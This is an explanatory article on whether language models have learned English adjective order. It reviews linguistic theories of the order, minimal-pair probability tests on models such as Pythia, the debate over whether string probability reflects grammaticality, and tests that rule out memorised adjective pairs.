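# Do language models know the grammar and style of a language? The case of adjective order

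## Adjective order, language models and three meanings of knowing a rule

Adjective order is the sequence of two or more adjectives that describe the same noun. English speakers say "large wooden box" and hardly ever "wooden large box", though both phrases use the same words and could describe the same box. Linguists have proposed explanations since the late nineteenth century but have not agreed on one. More recently, researchers have used the pattern to test language models, the neural networks behind today's chatbots, which assign probabilities to the next piece of text given the text before it. In *Black Big Boxes*, Jumelet, Bylinina and colleagues (2024) found that these models usually assign a higher probability to the order English writers use than to the reverse. Whether that amounts to knowing a rule of English depends on what "knowing" means and on what sort of rule this is, if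 it is a rule at all.

Children seem to learn the adjective order of their native language effortlessly, as *Logical Semantics and Commonsense Knowledge* (2018) notes, although nobody teaches it to them. Most adults could not state the rule and are often surprised to hear that there is one; articles about it have gone viral every year since 2014, according to Leivada (2022) in *Determining the cognitive biases behind a viral linguistic universal*. The examples people learn from are also rare. Leung, Emerson and Cotterell (2020), in *Investigating Cross-Linguistic Adjective Ordering Tendencies with a Latent-Variable Model*, examined 54,478 English noun phrases and found only 745, or 1.37%, with two or more adjectives. Any particular pair, such as "large" with "wooden", is much rarer still, so learners have to generalize from scattered examples to pairs they have never met.

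Speakers also drop the usual order when they have a reason to. In Jumelet and colleagues' example, "Take a WOODEN large box, not a plastic one", the stress on "wooden" contrasts this box with another. Fixed combinations of adjective and noun are also an exception. "A brown Chinese bear" follows the usual order, but Leung and colleagues point out that "a Chinese brown bear" is fine too, because "brown bear" names a kind of animal and "Chinese" modifies the whole phrase. With "house" in place of "bear", the second version no longer sounds natural. A model that always put size before material and colour before origin would have learned something about English adjective order, but it would miss these exceptions.

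### What decides the order

One long-standing answer sorts adjectives into classes by meaning and puts the classes in order. R. M. W. Dixon published a list of this kind in 1982, running from value and dimension down to colour. Richard Sproat and Chilin Shih argued in 1991 that size adjectives stand farther from the noun than colour adjectives in most languages. Guglielmo Cinque's well-known version has five classes: value, size, shape, colour and provenance. Scott's 2002 list, as Leivada adapts it, has fifteen, with subjective comment first, size third, and age, shape, colour, nationality and material at the end. "Large" is a size adjective and "wooden" a material adjective, so this list puts "large" before "wooden", as in "large wooden box".

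These lists rank adjectives by their distance from the noun, which in English gives a left-to-right order. In languages where adjectives follow the noun, the order tends to flip. Spanish has *una camisa negra fea*, word for word "a shirt black ugly", where English has "an ugly black shirt". Cinque and Scott hold that the hierarchy is innate and part of syntax, with a position reserved for each class of adjective.

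The lists predict a good deal but explain little. For example, they don't explain why material should come after size. Jumelet and colleagues make this complaint and add that studies of real text have found many counterexamples to various versions of the hierarchy. The lists have also grown, and Futrell, Dyer and Scontras (2020), in *What Determines the Order of Adjectives in English?*, note that some need more than twelve classes, each of which a child would have to learn. They prefer theories that give each adjective a number and derive the order from the numbers.

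Subjectivity is one such number. In 2017, Gregory Scontras and colleagues asked people to rate how subjective various adjectives are, and found that the more subjective adjective usually stands farther from the noun. Futrell and colleagues collected ratings of 398 adjectives from 264 participants, using a slider from "completely objective" (0) to "completely subjective" (1). "Big" scores 0.64 and "blue" 0.30, which fits the order "big blue box". The preference is stronger when the gap between the two scores is wider. The same reasoning applies to "large wooden box", since people can easily disagree about whether a box is large but seldom about whether it is wooden. A possible reason for this order is that it helps listeners identify objects. In 2019, Michael Franke and colleagues simulated speakers and listeners and found that, under certain assumptions about how meanings combine, listeners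 more often picked out the right object when the more subjective adjective came first.

Other theories look at how closely an adjective belongs with its noun. Words that predict each other tend to stand close together, perhaps because a listener's memory of earlier words is imperfect and a long gap makes the later word harder to process. Futrell and colleagues measure the closeness by pointwise mutual information:

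PMI(a : n) = log ( p(a, n) / ( p(a) · p(n) ) )

Here p(a, n) is the probability that an adjective–noun pair drawn at random from a body of text consists of the adjective a and the noun n, and p(a) and p(n) are the probabilities of each word separately. If the two words occurred together only as often as expected by chance, the ratio would be 1 and its logarithm 0.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that "wooden" is the adjective in one pair out of 1,000, "box" is the noun in one out of 500, and "wooden" occurs with "box" in one out of 50,000. By chance alone, the two would occur together in one pair out of 500,000, so the ratio is 10 and the PMI, with logarithms to base 2, is about 3.3. Suppose also that "large" is the adjective in one pair out of 100 and occurs with "box" in one out of 40,000. The ratio is then 1.25 and the PMI about 0.3. "Wooden" is more strongly associated with "box", so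 it goes next to it. Futrell and colleagues based their actual estimates on about 33 million adjective–noun pairs extracted from web text.

A related idea goes back to Paul Ziff in 1960. "Big" can describe nearly anything, whereas only a small set of nouns goes with "wooden", and so people say "big wooden spoon": the narrower adjective stands closer to the noun. Futrell and colleagues turned a version of this into a measure that they call information gain. It treats a noun phrase like a game of twenty questions, in which each word splits the possible referents into those it fits and those it doesn't:

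IG(a) = H(N) − ( share(Na) · H(Na) + share(Nc) · H(Nc) )

H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. N is the set of all nouns, Na is the set of nouns that occur with the adjective, and Nc is the set of all other nouns. The shares are the fractions of N in Na and Nc. The gain is how much uncertainty this split removes. Futrell and colleagues predicted that the adjective with the smaller gain comes first, so that the listener narrows down the possible nouns gradually.

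The later paper *Predicting cross-linguistic adjective order with information gain* (Dyer, Liu and colleagues, 2020) tested 32 languages and found the opposite pattern, with the larger-gain adjective tending to come first in English and most of the other languages. Its method picked the right order 68.7% of the time overall and 64.3% of the time in English, where guessing would give 50%. One of the two papers computes the gain over nouns and the other over whole noun phrases, so their results don't necessarily contradict each other. But the claim that information gain predicts adjective order can't be accepted or rejected until one specifies how the gain is computed and whether the adjective with the larger gain should come first.

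Length and frequency are the simplest possible explanations for adjective order. Shorter adjectives tend to come before longer ones, and common adjectives before rare ones, possibly because speakers say first whatever comes to mind first. "Large" is both shorter and more common than "wooden", so both tendencies put it first. Leivada reports that length matters mostly where the adjectives' classes don't determine their order, as with colour and shape.

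Nearly all of these accounts correctly predict the order in "large wooden box", so that phrase alone cannot decide between them, but their accuracy differs over many phrases. Jumelet and colleagues collected 9,396 English phrases with two adjectives and checked how often each factor alone predicted the order that the writer used. Subjectivity predicted it for 69.3% of phrases, pointwise mutual information for 62.4%, and the relative frequency of the two adjectives for 55.2%, where chance would give 50%. The best account that combines factors matches only about 71% of human preferences, a figure that Jumelet and colleagues cite from a 2023 study by William Dyer and others.

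Leung and colleagues wrote a small statistical model that sorts adjectives into fifteen classes and puts the classes in order. They had it learn the classes from text instead of choosing a cause in advance. It got 82% to 84% of English phrases right, and it did as well on phrases containing an adjective missing from its training phrases. Its order agreed with Cinque's on 96% of 250 test phrases, though it also learned a class that Cinque does not have, with words like "financial" and "technical", which sits even closer to the noun than nationality. Many of its errors were cases like the Chinese brown bear, such as "Italian secret service".

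They then trained the model on Czech, English, German and Russian and tested it on twenty other languages. Its accuracy was better than chance in all of them, from 67.3% in Estonian to 86.8% in Hebrew. They reversed the order for adjectives that follow the noun, and this worked for French and Spanish even though all four training languages put adjectives before the noun. This is good evidence that something about adjective order holds across languages. The paper's word "universal" is a bit strong, though, because all but four of the twenty-four languages are Indo-European. Accuracy on each of the four training languages was also higher when the training data included that language, so some of the pattern is specific to individual languages.

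The learned classes scored roughly ten points higher than the theories. Leung and colleagues warn that the comparison is loose because the datasets differ, but they take the gap as a sign that the theories still don't account for everything speakers do. So nobody can yet write the rule down in full, and testing whether a language model follows it means comparing the model with what people write or find natural.

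### How a language model is trained

To train a language model, developers split a very large amount of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and feed them to a network whose behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers called weights. The network uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that might come next. The training procedure then shifts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that did come next, and repeats this process through the rest of the text. The Pile, the text collection used to train the models that Jumelet and colleagues studied most closely, contains 300 billion tokens.

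The network is trained to predict the next word, without labels showing which words are adjectives. Suppose the text contains "she kept the letters in a large wooden box". After "large", the network gives "wooden" some probability, probably a low one, and the training step raises it. Because the network uses the same weights for every phrase, the step also slightly changes the probability of "wooden" after "huge" and perhaps of "plastic" after "large". If many such steps push in the same direction, the network may develop a general tendency to put size before material. It may also end up with a large store of particular word pairs. Training rewards better predictions however the network produces them, so it does not favour a rule over a store as such.

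This first stage is called pre-training. Jumelet (2024), in *Finding Structure in Language Models*, describes two kinds of model it produces. Masked models fill a gap in a sentence and can use the words on both sides. Causal models use only the words that come before, so they can write text by picking a next word from their own probabilities, adding it and repeating the process. Chatbots are causal models that have also gone through post-training, in which developers train them further on examples of instructions with good responses, then reward them for answers that human raters prefer. Post-training changes which replies are likely, so a chatbot's probabilities are no longer simply estimates of how an ordinary text would continue.

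A causal model gives a probability to a single next token, but one can put these together into the probability of a whole sequence, its string probability. One multiplies the probability of the first word by that of the second given the first, then by that of the third given the first two, and so on. Since the product soon becomes tiny, researchers take logarithms and add:

log P(w1 w2 … wn) = log P(w1) + log P(w2 | w1) + … + log P(wn | w1 … wn−1)

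Suppose a model gives "large" a probability of 0.002 after "the", then "wooden" 0.004 and "box" 0.02. (The numbers are again made up.) The product is 0.00000016, and its natural logarithm is about −15.6. For the other order, suppose "wooden" has a probability of 0.0005 after "the", then "large" 0.0001 and "box" 0.01. The logarithm of that product is about −21.4. The first string is therefore about 320 times as probable as the second. Most of the difference arises at the second adjective, because "large" is improbable after "wooden".

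A string's probability is by itself weak evidence of whether the string is grammatical. Other things being equal, probability is lower for longer sentences, sentences with rare words and sentences about unlikely events. "Large wooden xylophone" will probably score below "large wooden box" in any model, although both are correct. To control for these factors, researchers use minimal pairs, which are two strings that differ only in the feature under test. "Large wooden box" and "wooden large box" have the same words and describe the same thing, so any difference in probability must come from the order.

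### Between grammar and style

The usual minimal pair in this research tests a rule stricter than adjective order. In "the keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb has to agree with "keys". "The keys to the cabinet is on the table" is a mistake in standard English, and stressing a word does not make it correct. Linguists call such a rule a hard constraint, meaning that a sentence that breaks it is ungrammatical. Choices of style are at the other extreme. "She gave the boy a book" and "she gave a book to the boy" are both fine, and a speaker who prefers one in some context would hardly notice the other.

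Adjective order lies somewhere between the two, and linguists do not agree on where. Leivada lists the words others have used for phrases in the wrong order, including "ungrammatical", "semantically incorrect", "awkward", "odd" and "marked". Linguists who put the hierarchy into syntax need something close to a hard constraint, while those who derive the order from subjectivity or information need only a soft one, a preference that varies in strength and gives way when something else matters more.

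Leivada tested this with 139 native speakers of Greek living abroad. They judged whether Greek sentences such as "I bought a square black table" were correct, wrong or neither. Half the sentences used the expected adjective order and half reversed it. "Correct" was the most common answer for both orders. The expected order still got better ratings, clearly for size with nationality and for subjective comment with material, but not clearly for shape with colour, which are adjacent on Scott's list. People did not take reliably longer to judge the reversed sentences. She concludes that the reversed orders are well-formed and that the preferences are real but variable.

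That is quite strong evidence against a hard constraint, at least in Greek, but weaker evidence of how strong the preference is. Someone who finds "wooden large box" clumsy but not wrong may still tick "correct", because a three-point scale has no option for that judgment.

Reading times don't contradict this, though they seem to at first, because slower reading shows that an adjective order was unexpected, not that it was wrong. *Universal linguistic hierarchies are not innately wired. Evidence from multiple adjectives* describes an experiment in which people read sentences word by word and slowed down over "the red big balloon" compared with "the big red balloon". When readers reached "big", they could not yet know how the sentence would end. It might have gone on to contrast the red balloon with a blue one, which would have made the order appropriate.

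Adjective order is therefore better described as a soft constraint, although it is a strong one in cases like "large wooden box", where the two adjective classes are far apart. A perfect model would get subject–verb agreement right every time, but no model should score 100% on adjective order, because writers sometimes have good reasons for the unusual order. Tests should also measure the strength of a model's preference as well as its direction, because a model with an equally strong preference for every pair would differ from Leivada's speakers, who hardly cared about the order of shape and colour adjectives.

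### Three things that "the model knows the rule" can mean

Someone who says that a language model knows the rule for adjective order may be making any of three claims.

In the weakest sense, knowing the rule means conforming to it. The model's output matches the order that English speakers use, whatever produces the match. Researchers can test this directly by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the two orders of many adjective pairs. The test includes pairs that were absent from the training text, and it covers both neutral contexts and contexts where a speaker would reverse the order.

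A stronger claim is that the model has tacit knowledge of the rule, meaning that a single state or mechanism inside it is the common cause of all the behaviour the rule describes, although the rule is not written out anywhere. The philosopher Martin Davies has given conditions for this sort of knowledge, and English speakers who order adjectives faultlessly but cannot say how may well have it. Output alone cannot show that a model has it, because a long list of separate word pairs could produce much the same output as one mechanism. Researchers therefore have to look inside the network. They can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict a property such as "size adjective" from the internal activations. They can also intervene by changing the activations or weights to see whether the preference changes for all the relevant pairs together or only for a few.

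The third claim is that the model believes something about adjective order, such as that size adjectives come before material adjectives in English. This means that the model has a state that represents the order this way, that is defective if the representation is false, and that the model can use in reasoning on many subjects. Philosophers disagree about how much a state must do to count as a belief. Relevant evidence would include the model's answers to questions about the rule and whether they match the order in its own writing. It would also include what the model does with the rule in other tasks, such as explaining a learner's mistake or working out how adjectives might be ordered in an unfamiliar language where they follow the noun.

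## Measuring whether a model prefers the right order

The usual way to test a language model on adjective order is to take a noun phrase that somebody wrote, swap its adjectives and see which version the model gives the higher probability. To do this, Jumelet and colleagues started from a ten-million-word collection of Wikipedia articles, books and transcribed conversation, and kept the sentences with at least two words from a list of 11,000 adjectives. They then used a parser, a program that works out which words modify which, to pick out the sentences where two adjectives describe the same noun. The revised version of their paper uses 9,396 sentences.

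Swapping the adjectives sometimes requires changing the article too. "A full athletic scholarship" has to become "an athletic full scholarship", because a model would give "a athletic" a low probability whatever it had learned about adjective order.

The score for each phrase is a difference between two log probabilities:

preference = log P(A1 A2 N | C) − log P(A2 A1 N | C)

A1 and A2 are the adjectives in the order the writer used, N is the noun, and C is the text before the phrase. A positive score means the model prefers the writer's order. Jumelet and colleagues also score each phrase with only the word "The" in front of it.

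Suppose the original sentence is "she kept the letters in a large wooden box". The table gives invented log probabilities for each word in "large wooden box" and in "wooden large box".

| Order | First adjective | Second adjective | Noun | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| large wooden box | −6.0 | −5.1 | −3.1 | −14.2 |
| wooden large box | −6.4 | −8.7 | −3.7 | −18.8 |
| Difference | 0.4 | 3.6 | 0.6 | 4.6 |

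The preference is 4.6. Since these are natural logarithms, raising e (about 2.718) to the power 4.6 gives the ratio of the two probabilities, about 100. This imaginary model therefore assigns "large wooden box" about 100 times the probability of "wooden large box" in that sentence. A score of 2.3 would mean a ratio of about ten, and a score of 0 would mean no preference.

Two measures summarise the scores for thousands of phrases. Accuracy is the share of phrases with a positive score, so a model that guessed would get 50%. The average score measures how strongly the model prefers the right order.

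### How well the models do

Most of the results come from Pythia, a family of eight models made for research. They range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters (another name for the weights), and all were trained on the Pile. When the models could use the preceding text, accuracy rose from 85.0% for the smallest to 91.7% for the largest. Jumelet and colleagues also tested four newer families, Llama 3, OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Qwen3, which scored between 89% and 91%.

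Even a model that is very small by current standards has the preference, and more training doesn't seem to add much. Llama 3 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, some fifty times as many as the Pile contains, but does no better than the largest Pythia model. This may be because many of the remaining errors are on phrases in which the writer used an unusual order.

The choice of test sentences can also change accuracy by a few percentage points. The first version of the paper used only 2,678 sentences and reported 89.6% for the smallest Pythia model and 94.1% for the largest. Small differences between models therefore don't mean much unless the models were tested on the same sentences.

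The theories of adjective order do much worse than the models. Subjectivity gets 69.3% of phrases right, almost 16 percentage points less than even the smallest Pythia model, and mutual information trails that model by almost 23 points. The comparison is a bit unfair to subjectivity, which can only be tested on phrases where people have rated both adjectives. In the first version of the paper, that left 1,005 phrases.

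Jumelet and colleagues looked at three predictors on those 1,005 phrases: subjectivity, mutual information and length. At least one predictor was right for 93.1% of the phrases, and the largest Pythia model was right for nearly all of those. They ask whether the models "hide" a theory that goes beyond the known factors. However, three random guesses per phrase would include at least one correct guess 87.5% of the time, so 93.1% is less impressive than it sounds. All three predictors were right for only 213 phrases, about as many as one would expect if their successes were independent.

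Subjectivity is the best of the three at predicting which adjective comes first, but it barely predicts how strongly the model prefers that order. In the first version of the paper, the rank correlation between the subjectivity gap and the largest Pythia model's score was only 0.07, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. For mutual information it was 0.27. Whatever produces the model's preference probably doesn't closely follow the subjectivity theory.

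### When and where the preference appears

Pythia's developers saved copies of each model throughout training, more often near the start. Jumelet and colleagues scored the copies of the 1.4-billion-parameter model and found three phases. At first the model had no consistent preference for adjective order. Then a preference formed rapidly. After about 2,000 training steps, or 1.4% of the total, the preference stayed much the same, except that the preceding text came to influence it more.

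They conclude that adjective order is a fairly low-level feature of language, which a model picks up early. This is early only relative to the rest of training, since the model has by then processed about 4 billion tokens, far more language than a child ever hears. Early learning also doesn't show what kind of thing the model has learned, because the frequencies of single words and word pairs are among the first things it picks up.

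Within a phrase, the difference is largest at the second adjective, as in the invented example. "Wooden" is a good first word, since "box" might follow directly. In isolated phrases, the two adjectives are on average about equally probable in first position. When the preceding text is included, the writer's first adjective is already the more probable of the two in that position.

The noun is also less probable after the swapped adjectives than after the original ones, so a test that scored only the second adjective would miss part of the preference. It would also compare the probability of "wooden" after "large" with that of "large" after "wooden", which differ partly because "large" is the more common word. Adding up the scores for the whole phrase removes much of that problem, because each adjective counts once in each total.

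### What the score can get wrong

The method treats the order that somebody used as the correct one, which is usually reasonable, but not always. In one transcribed conversation, a speaker mentions "these wooden old chairs". The largest Pythia model prefers "old wooden chairs" by 6.0 units, or a factor of about 400, and most English speakers would probably prefer that order too, but the test counts the model's preference as an error. The test also counts it as an error when the model prefers "rectal foreign bodies" to a speaker's "foreign rectal bodies", although "foreign body" is a fixed phrase, like "brown bear", and the model's order keeps it together.

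Other mistakes raise the model's scores. The test set includes Shakespeare's line "Be it thy course to busy giddy minds" because the parser took "busy" for an adjective. It is a verb here, so changing the phrase to "to giddy busy minds" does not swap two adjectives. The model prefers the original by 26.2 units, one of the largest scores that Jumelet and colleagues list. The example counts as a correct answer and raises the average considerably, even though it does not test adjective order.

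Another risk is that a model may have memorised that line, since Shakespeare's plays are all over the internet. The test sentences come from Wikipedia, books and conversation, and the Pile also contains Wikipedia and many books, so some of the sentences must be in both. Memorisation is more likely to affect scores that use the preceding text than scores for isolated phrases, because the opening of a famous sentence can be enough for the model to reproduce the rest. Even when the sentence is new to the model, the pair of adjectives has nearly always appeared in its training data.

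Asking people which order they prefer for each phrase could avoid the doubtful cases. This would be slow and expensive for 9,396 phrases, but asking about a sample would help show how many of the remaining errors are real.

A model's preferences can also get stronger without getting more accurate. Among the Pythia models, accuracy levels off at about 1 billion parameters, while the average score keeps rising. Jumelet and colleagues describe the larger models as more certain of their judgments. Greater certainty isn't necessarily better, since speakers care much less about the order of some pairs than of others. A better measure would check whether the model's preferences are strong for the same phrases as people's.

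### Why the two strings have to match

A string's probability also depends on its length, its words and what it describes, so a low probability alone does not show that "wooden large box" is bad English. These other influences can even give an ungrammatical sentence a higher probability than a grammatical one.

"The key to the cabinets are on the table" breaks the agreement rule, but people make this mistake quite often because the plural "cabinets" comes right before the verb, and keys on tables are an ordinary topic. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compares it with a grammatical sentence about a key to the cabinets that was too rusty to fit the keyhole. People are much less likely to write the second sentence because it is longer and describes something unusual.

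They take the example from a 2025 article by Roger Levy, Yoon Kim and Danny Fox, and report that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, makes the grammatical sentence 146 trillion times as probable as the ungrammatical one. They probably reversed the direction, because the example is supposed to show that a grammatical sentence can be less probable than an ungrammatical one. The size of the ratio also fits the reverse direction. The rusty-key sentence has nine more words, and if each made the string about 37 times less probable, the ratio would be about 146 trillion.

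The idea that grammaticality and probability differ is much older than language models. In 1957 Noam Chomsky made up the sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is nonsense but grammatical, and noted that the same words in reverse are ungrammatical. Futrell (2026) uses a similar pair in his lecture slides. GPT-2 gives "Flavorless sour thoughts dream angrily" a probability of about 2⁻⁹⁰ and the reversed string about 2⁻⁹³. The grammatical version is about eight times as probable, but both probabilities are so small that a reader couldn't tell from either one alone which string is English.

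Researchers got around this with minimal pairs, such as "The key to the cabinets is on the table" and the same sentence with "are". In 2016 Tal Linzen, Emmanuel Dupoux and Yoav Goldberg tested whether an older type of network could match verbs to their subjects, and over the next four years others extended the work to many more rules. The best-known collection of minimal pairs, BLiMP (the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs), appeared in 2020 and has about 67,000.

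### The argument for minimal pairs

Most people who used minimal pairs defended them only briefly. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, worked out when the method is justified. They begin with how text comes about. Someone has a message to express and either puts it into words correctly or makes an error. The probability of a string is then a sum over all the messages that could lie behind it:

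P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) · P(g | m) · P(m)

Here s is the string, m is a message, and g is 1 if the speaker expresses the message according to the grammar and 0 if there is an error. The sum runs over all messages and both values of g.

Two assumptions make this easier to use. Each message has exactly one grammatical form, and errors are rare and usually small, so that an ungrammatical string looks much like the sentence the speaker intended. Let ε be the chance of an error and K the number of different errors that a speaker could make at that point. If only one message is likely enough to matter, the correct string s and a string s′ with one error have roughly these probabilities:

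P(s) ≈ P(m) · (1 − ε)

P(s′) ≈ P(m) · (1 − ε) · ε / K

Dividing the first by the second gives K/ε. The message cancels out, so the ratio depends only on how likely the error is, whether the sentence is about a key on a table or a colourless idea.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that speakers make an error once in 100 sentences and that there are ten equally likely errors. "The key to the cabinets is on the table" is then 1,000 times as probable as the version with "are". Suppose also that people are a billion times as likely to talk about a key on a table as about the rusty key. The ungrammatical table sentence is then about a million times as probable as the grammatical sentence about rust. A model with these probabilities would have learned the agreement rule but would still give the ungrammatical sentence in this unmatched pair the higher probability.

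The calculation also shows how a minimal pair can fail when its two strings don't share a message. "The key to the cabinets are on the table" might be a botched version of "The keys to the cabinets are on the table", which is as close to it as the version with "is". If people talk about several keys more often than about one, the string with "are" gets some extra probability from that other message. Hu and colleagues report that GPT-2 assigns a higher probability to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" than to the grammatical "The moons emerge", presumably because people usually talk about one moon.

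Hu and colleagues tested three predictions on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. One was that if both strings in a pair express the same message, their log probabilities should be correlated across pairs. The correlation was strong, but it was weaker for pairs whose strings differed more in meaning.

The size of the difference should also match people's judgments. Hu and colleagues tested this with sentences from linguistics publications that native speakers had rated one at a time on a seven-point scale. When people rated the two sentences of a pair very differently, the models tended to show a big difference too. As predicted, the match was weaker in English for pairs with less similar meanings, but there was no clear effect of this kind in Chinese. Of the three tests, this is the best way to check whether the size of a score means anything, but nobody seems to have run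 it with human ratings for the adjective phrases.

The last prediction is that probability should separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly when they aren't compared in pairs. Hu and colleagues pooled all the English sentences and measured how often a random grammatical sentence scored higher than a random ungrammatical one. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect sorting 1. GPT-2 and Llama 3 never got above 0.75, even with scores corrected for sentence length and word frequency. On ordinary minimal pairs, the same models scored the grammatical sentence higher about 80% of the time.

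The gap between 0.75 and 80% is smaller than one might expect, although 0.75 is the upper limit for the best of several corrected scores. A stronger reason not to look for a cut-off is that no cut-off on raw probability could separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, even in a model with perfect grammar. Grammatical sentences can be any length, and their probability shrinks towards zero as they get longer, so for any ungrammatical string there are grammatical sentences that are less probable.

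### The argument against

Evelina Leivada, who ran the Greek experiment, is among the main critics of this method. In papers from 2024, she and others argued that people can tell whether a sentence is grammatical without comparing it to another, so a model that needs the comparison differs from people. They also argued that if probability reflected grammaticality, a probability cut-off should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Hu and colleagues argue that the lack of such a cut-off is to be expected, because a sentence's probability also depends on its message.

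Most minimal-pair studies test only one kind of oddity, a grammatical error, so they can't show whether the drop in probability is specific to grammar. In *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) compared grammatical errors with other kinds of oddity. They wrote 50 ordinary sentences, such as "John was craving a glass of cold water", and made four variants of each, replacing "cold water" with "cold beer" (normal but less frequent), "water cold" (ungrammatical), "cold tears" (grammatical but strange) or "cold laptops" (grammatical but hardly meaningful). If probability is a good guide to grammar, "water cold" should stand out as the least probable.

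The comparison used surprisal, the negative logarithm of probability, which rises as probability falls. The ungrammatical sentences, such as those with "water cold", had much higher surprisal than the "cold beer" sentences in all eight models. But they did not differ significantly from the "cold tears" sentences in seven of the models, and in the eighth, a version of DeepSeek-R1, the "cold tears" sentences had higher surprisal. The "cold laptops" sentences had higher surprisal than the ungrammatical ones in every model, by between 2.3 and 4.7 units.

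Leivada and colleagues conclude that probability is too blunt a measure to show what a model has learned about syntax. They compare using it to judging how salty a dish is by the faces of the people eating it. Too much salt makes people grimace, but so does too much oregano. If every bad dish in the experiment is too salty, grimaces will seem to measure salt perfectly.

The experiment does show that a low probability doesn't imply a grammatical error. Hu and colleagues would agree, because their formula gives "a glass of cold laptops" a low probability for being a very unlikely message. Leivada and colleagues see this as a retreat from earlier work, which they say treated probability as a good proxy for grammaticality. They think the newer paper weakens that claim but keeps the main conclusion.

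The total for an ungrammatical sentence may also understate how unexpected its error is. "A glass of water" is a very common phrase, and so, no doubt, is "a car" after "was gifted", as in another example, "gifted a car luxurious". The reversed versions therefore start with a word to which the models probably give a higher probability than to the adjective in the original, and this partly offsets the lower probability of the last word. All 50 ungrammatical sentences also have the same error, a noun before its adjective, so they cover only a small part of English grammar.

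Researchers still dispute whether a difference in probability within a well-matched pair is evidence of grammatical knowledge. "Cold water" and "water cold" have the same words and presumably the same message, so neither should explain why models clearly prefer the first. On this narrower question, Hu and colleagues have the better argument. It is still reasonable to want a test that works on single sentences. Wang and colleagues found that a probe on a model's internal activations separates grammatical from ungrammatical unpaired sentences better than string probability does. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) checks whether such probes merely pick up probability.

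This dispute matters less for adjective order than for agreement. "Wooden large box" is not an error, so in Hu and colleagues' terms both orders are grammatical strings, and the ratio K/ε does not apply. The score of 4.6 in the example measures how much more usual one wording is than the other in that sentence. A speaker contrasting a wooden box with a plastic one has a slightly different message, and in that context a good model should give "wooden large box" a higher probability than it would elsewhere.

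Leivada and colleagues have another objection, though, that applies fully to adjective order. They argue that a model may assign a low probability to a string simply because it is unlike the strings in the training text, whatever rule it breaks. The two phrases in a minimal pair have the same words and message, but their sequences necessarily differ. "Large wooden" is common in English text and "wooden large" is rare, so a model that had stored only those two facts would pass the test on this phrase.

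## Ruling out memorised phrases

A model that had only stored how often each pair of adjectives occurred in its training text would not have learned anything general about adjectives. It would get "large wooden" and "big red" right from separate, unconnected entries, and it would have no basis for ordering a pair that never occurred.

Memorisation is hard to rule out as an explanation of the models' preferences because the training texts are so large. The Pile contains almost any pair of adjectives a tester is likely to think of. Researchers have compared the models with simple counts, tested them on pairs that had not yet come up in training, and trained new models on text without the relevant phrases. Each of these tests is harder to pass by memorisation than the one before.

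### Comparing the models with counts

Jumelet and colleagues counted phrases in the Pile with Infini-gram, a search engine for very large text collections. An n-gram is a sequence of n words, so "large wooden" is an n-gram of two words and "large wooden box" one of three. For each phrase in their test set, they compared the count for the writer's order with the count for the reverse:

pair score = log #(A1 A2) − log #(A2 A1)

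The sign # means "number of occurrences". If the Pile contained "large wooden" 20,000 times and "wooden large" 50 times (both numbers are invented), the ratio would be 400 and the score about 6.0. A positive score means the writer's order is more common in the Pile. The researchers calculated similar scores for single adjectives, an adjective with its noun, and the whole phrase.

| Basis of the prediction | Example | Orders predicted correctly |
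|---|---|---|
| Count of each adjective | "large" against "wooden" | 55.2% |
| Count of adjective with noun | "wooden box" against "large box" | 60.6% |
| Count of preceding word with adjective | "a large" against "a wooden" | 61.7% |
| Count of whole phrase | "large wooden box" against "wooden large box" | 76.7% |
| Count of adjective pair | "large wooden" against "wooden large" | 86.8% |
| Largest Pythia model, phrase alone | | 88.1% |
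| Largest Pythia model, with preceding text | | 91.7% |

A list of adjective pairs with their counts would therefore predict the order almost as well as a 12-billion-parameter network that is given only the phrase. Counts of the whole phrase do worse than counts of the pair, even though they take the noun into account, because many of the phrases never occur in the Pile in either order and so give no basis for a prediction.

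The 86.8% shows only that a memoriser could get a high score on this test, not that Pythia works like such a list. The counts and the test's correct answers both come from the order writers used. If writers follow a rule, the counts will reflect it, and so will the preferences of a model that has learned the rule.

The strength of the preferences is more informative. If Pythia's preferences came directly from the pair counts, they should be strongest where the counts are most lopsided. For phrases without context, the rank correlation between preference strength and lopsidedness is 0.56, which is higher than for any of the other counts but well below 1. With the preceding text included, it is 0.55, whereas the scores of Llama 3, OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Qwen3 correlate with Pythia's at between 0.76 and 0.84. Pythia's scores therefore correlate more strongly with those of models trained on other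 text than with the pair counts from its own training text. Something besides those counts must affect all five models in a similar way. It could be a general preference about adjectives or another statistic, such as how well each adjective fits the words before it.

### Pairs the model had not yet seen

Memorised pairs don't help a model order a pair it has never seen, so unseen pairs make a better test. However, only 39 of the 9,396 phrases in the test set have an adjective pair that never occurs in the Pile. Jumelet and colleagues considered collecting more rare pairs, but the usual order of a rare pair is hard to establish, and they would have had to ask many people for judgments.

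Jumelet and colleagues used copies of the Pythia models saved early in training. Pythia's developers published the order of the training text, so researchers can work out which text each copy was trained on. The team went through the first 10% of training, about 29 billion tokens, and recorded every occurrence of the adjective pairs in the test set. For each copy, they sorted the pairs into those that had occurred never, once, two to ten times and more than ten times. They kept only pairs whose reverse had never occurred. If "large wooden" was in the unseen group, for example, neither "large wooden" nor "wooden large" had appeared in that copy's training text.

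They tested the models with 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters, and accuracy on unseen pairs reached about 85%. A list of pairs would have scored 50%. The cruder counts in the table don't seem to explain the result either, since counts of single adjectives, adjectives with nouns, or preceding words each score no higher than 62% on the full test set. A combination of these counts might do better, though, particularly because the models could also use the rest of the preceding text.

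Later in training, accuracy on unseen pairs falls, although the models do not get worse at adjective order overall. Jumelet and colleagues think this is because the remaining pairs are harder. A pair leaves the unseen group once it appears in the training text, so common pairs leave early, and those still unseen after 20 billion tokens are rare or strange. Some aren't adjective pairs. The test set includes "bandy crooked words", where "bandy" is a verb, and the garbled "a alone decisive battle".

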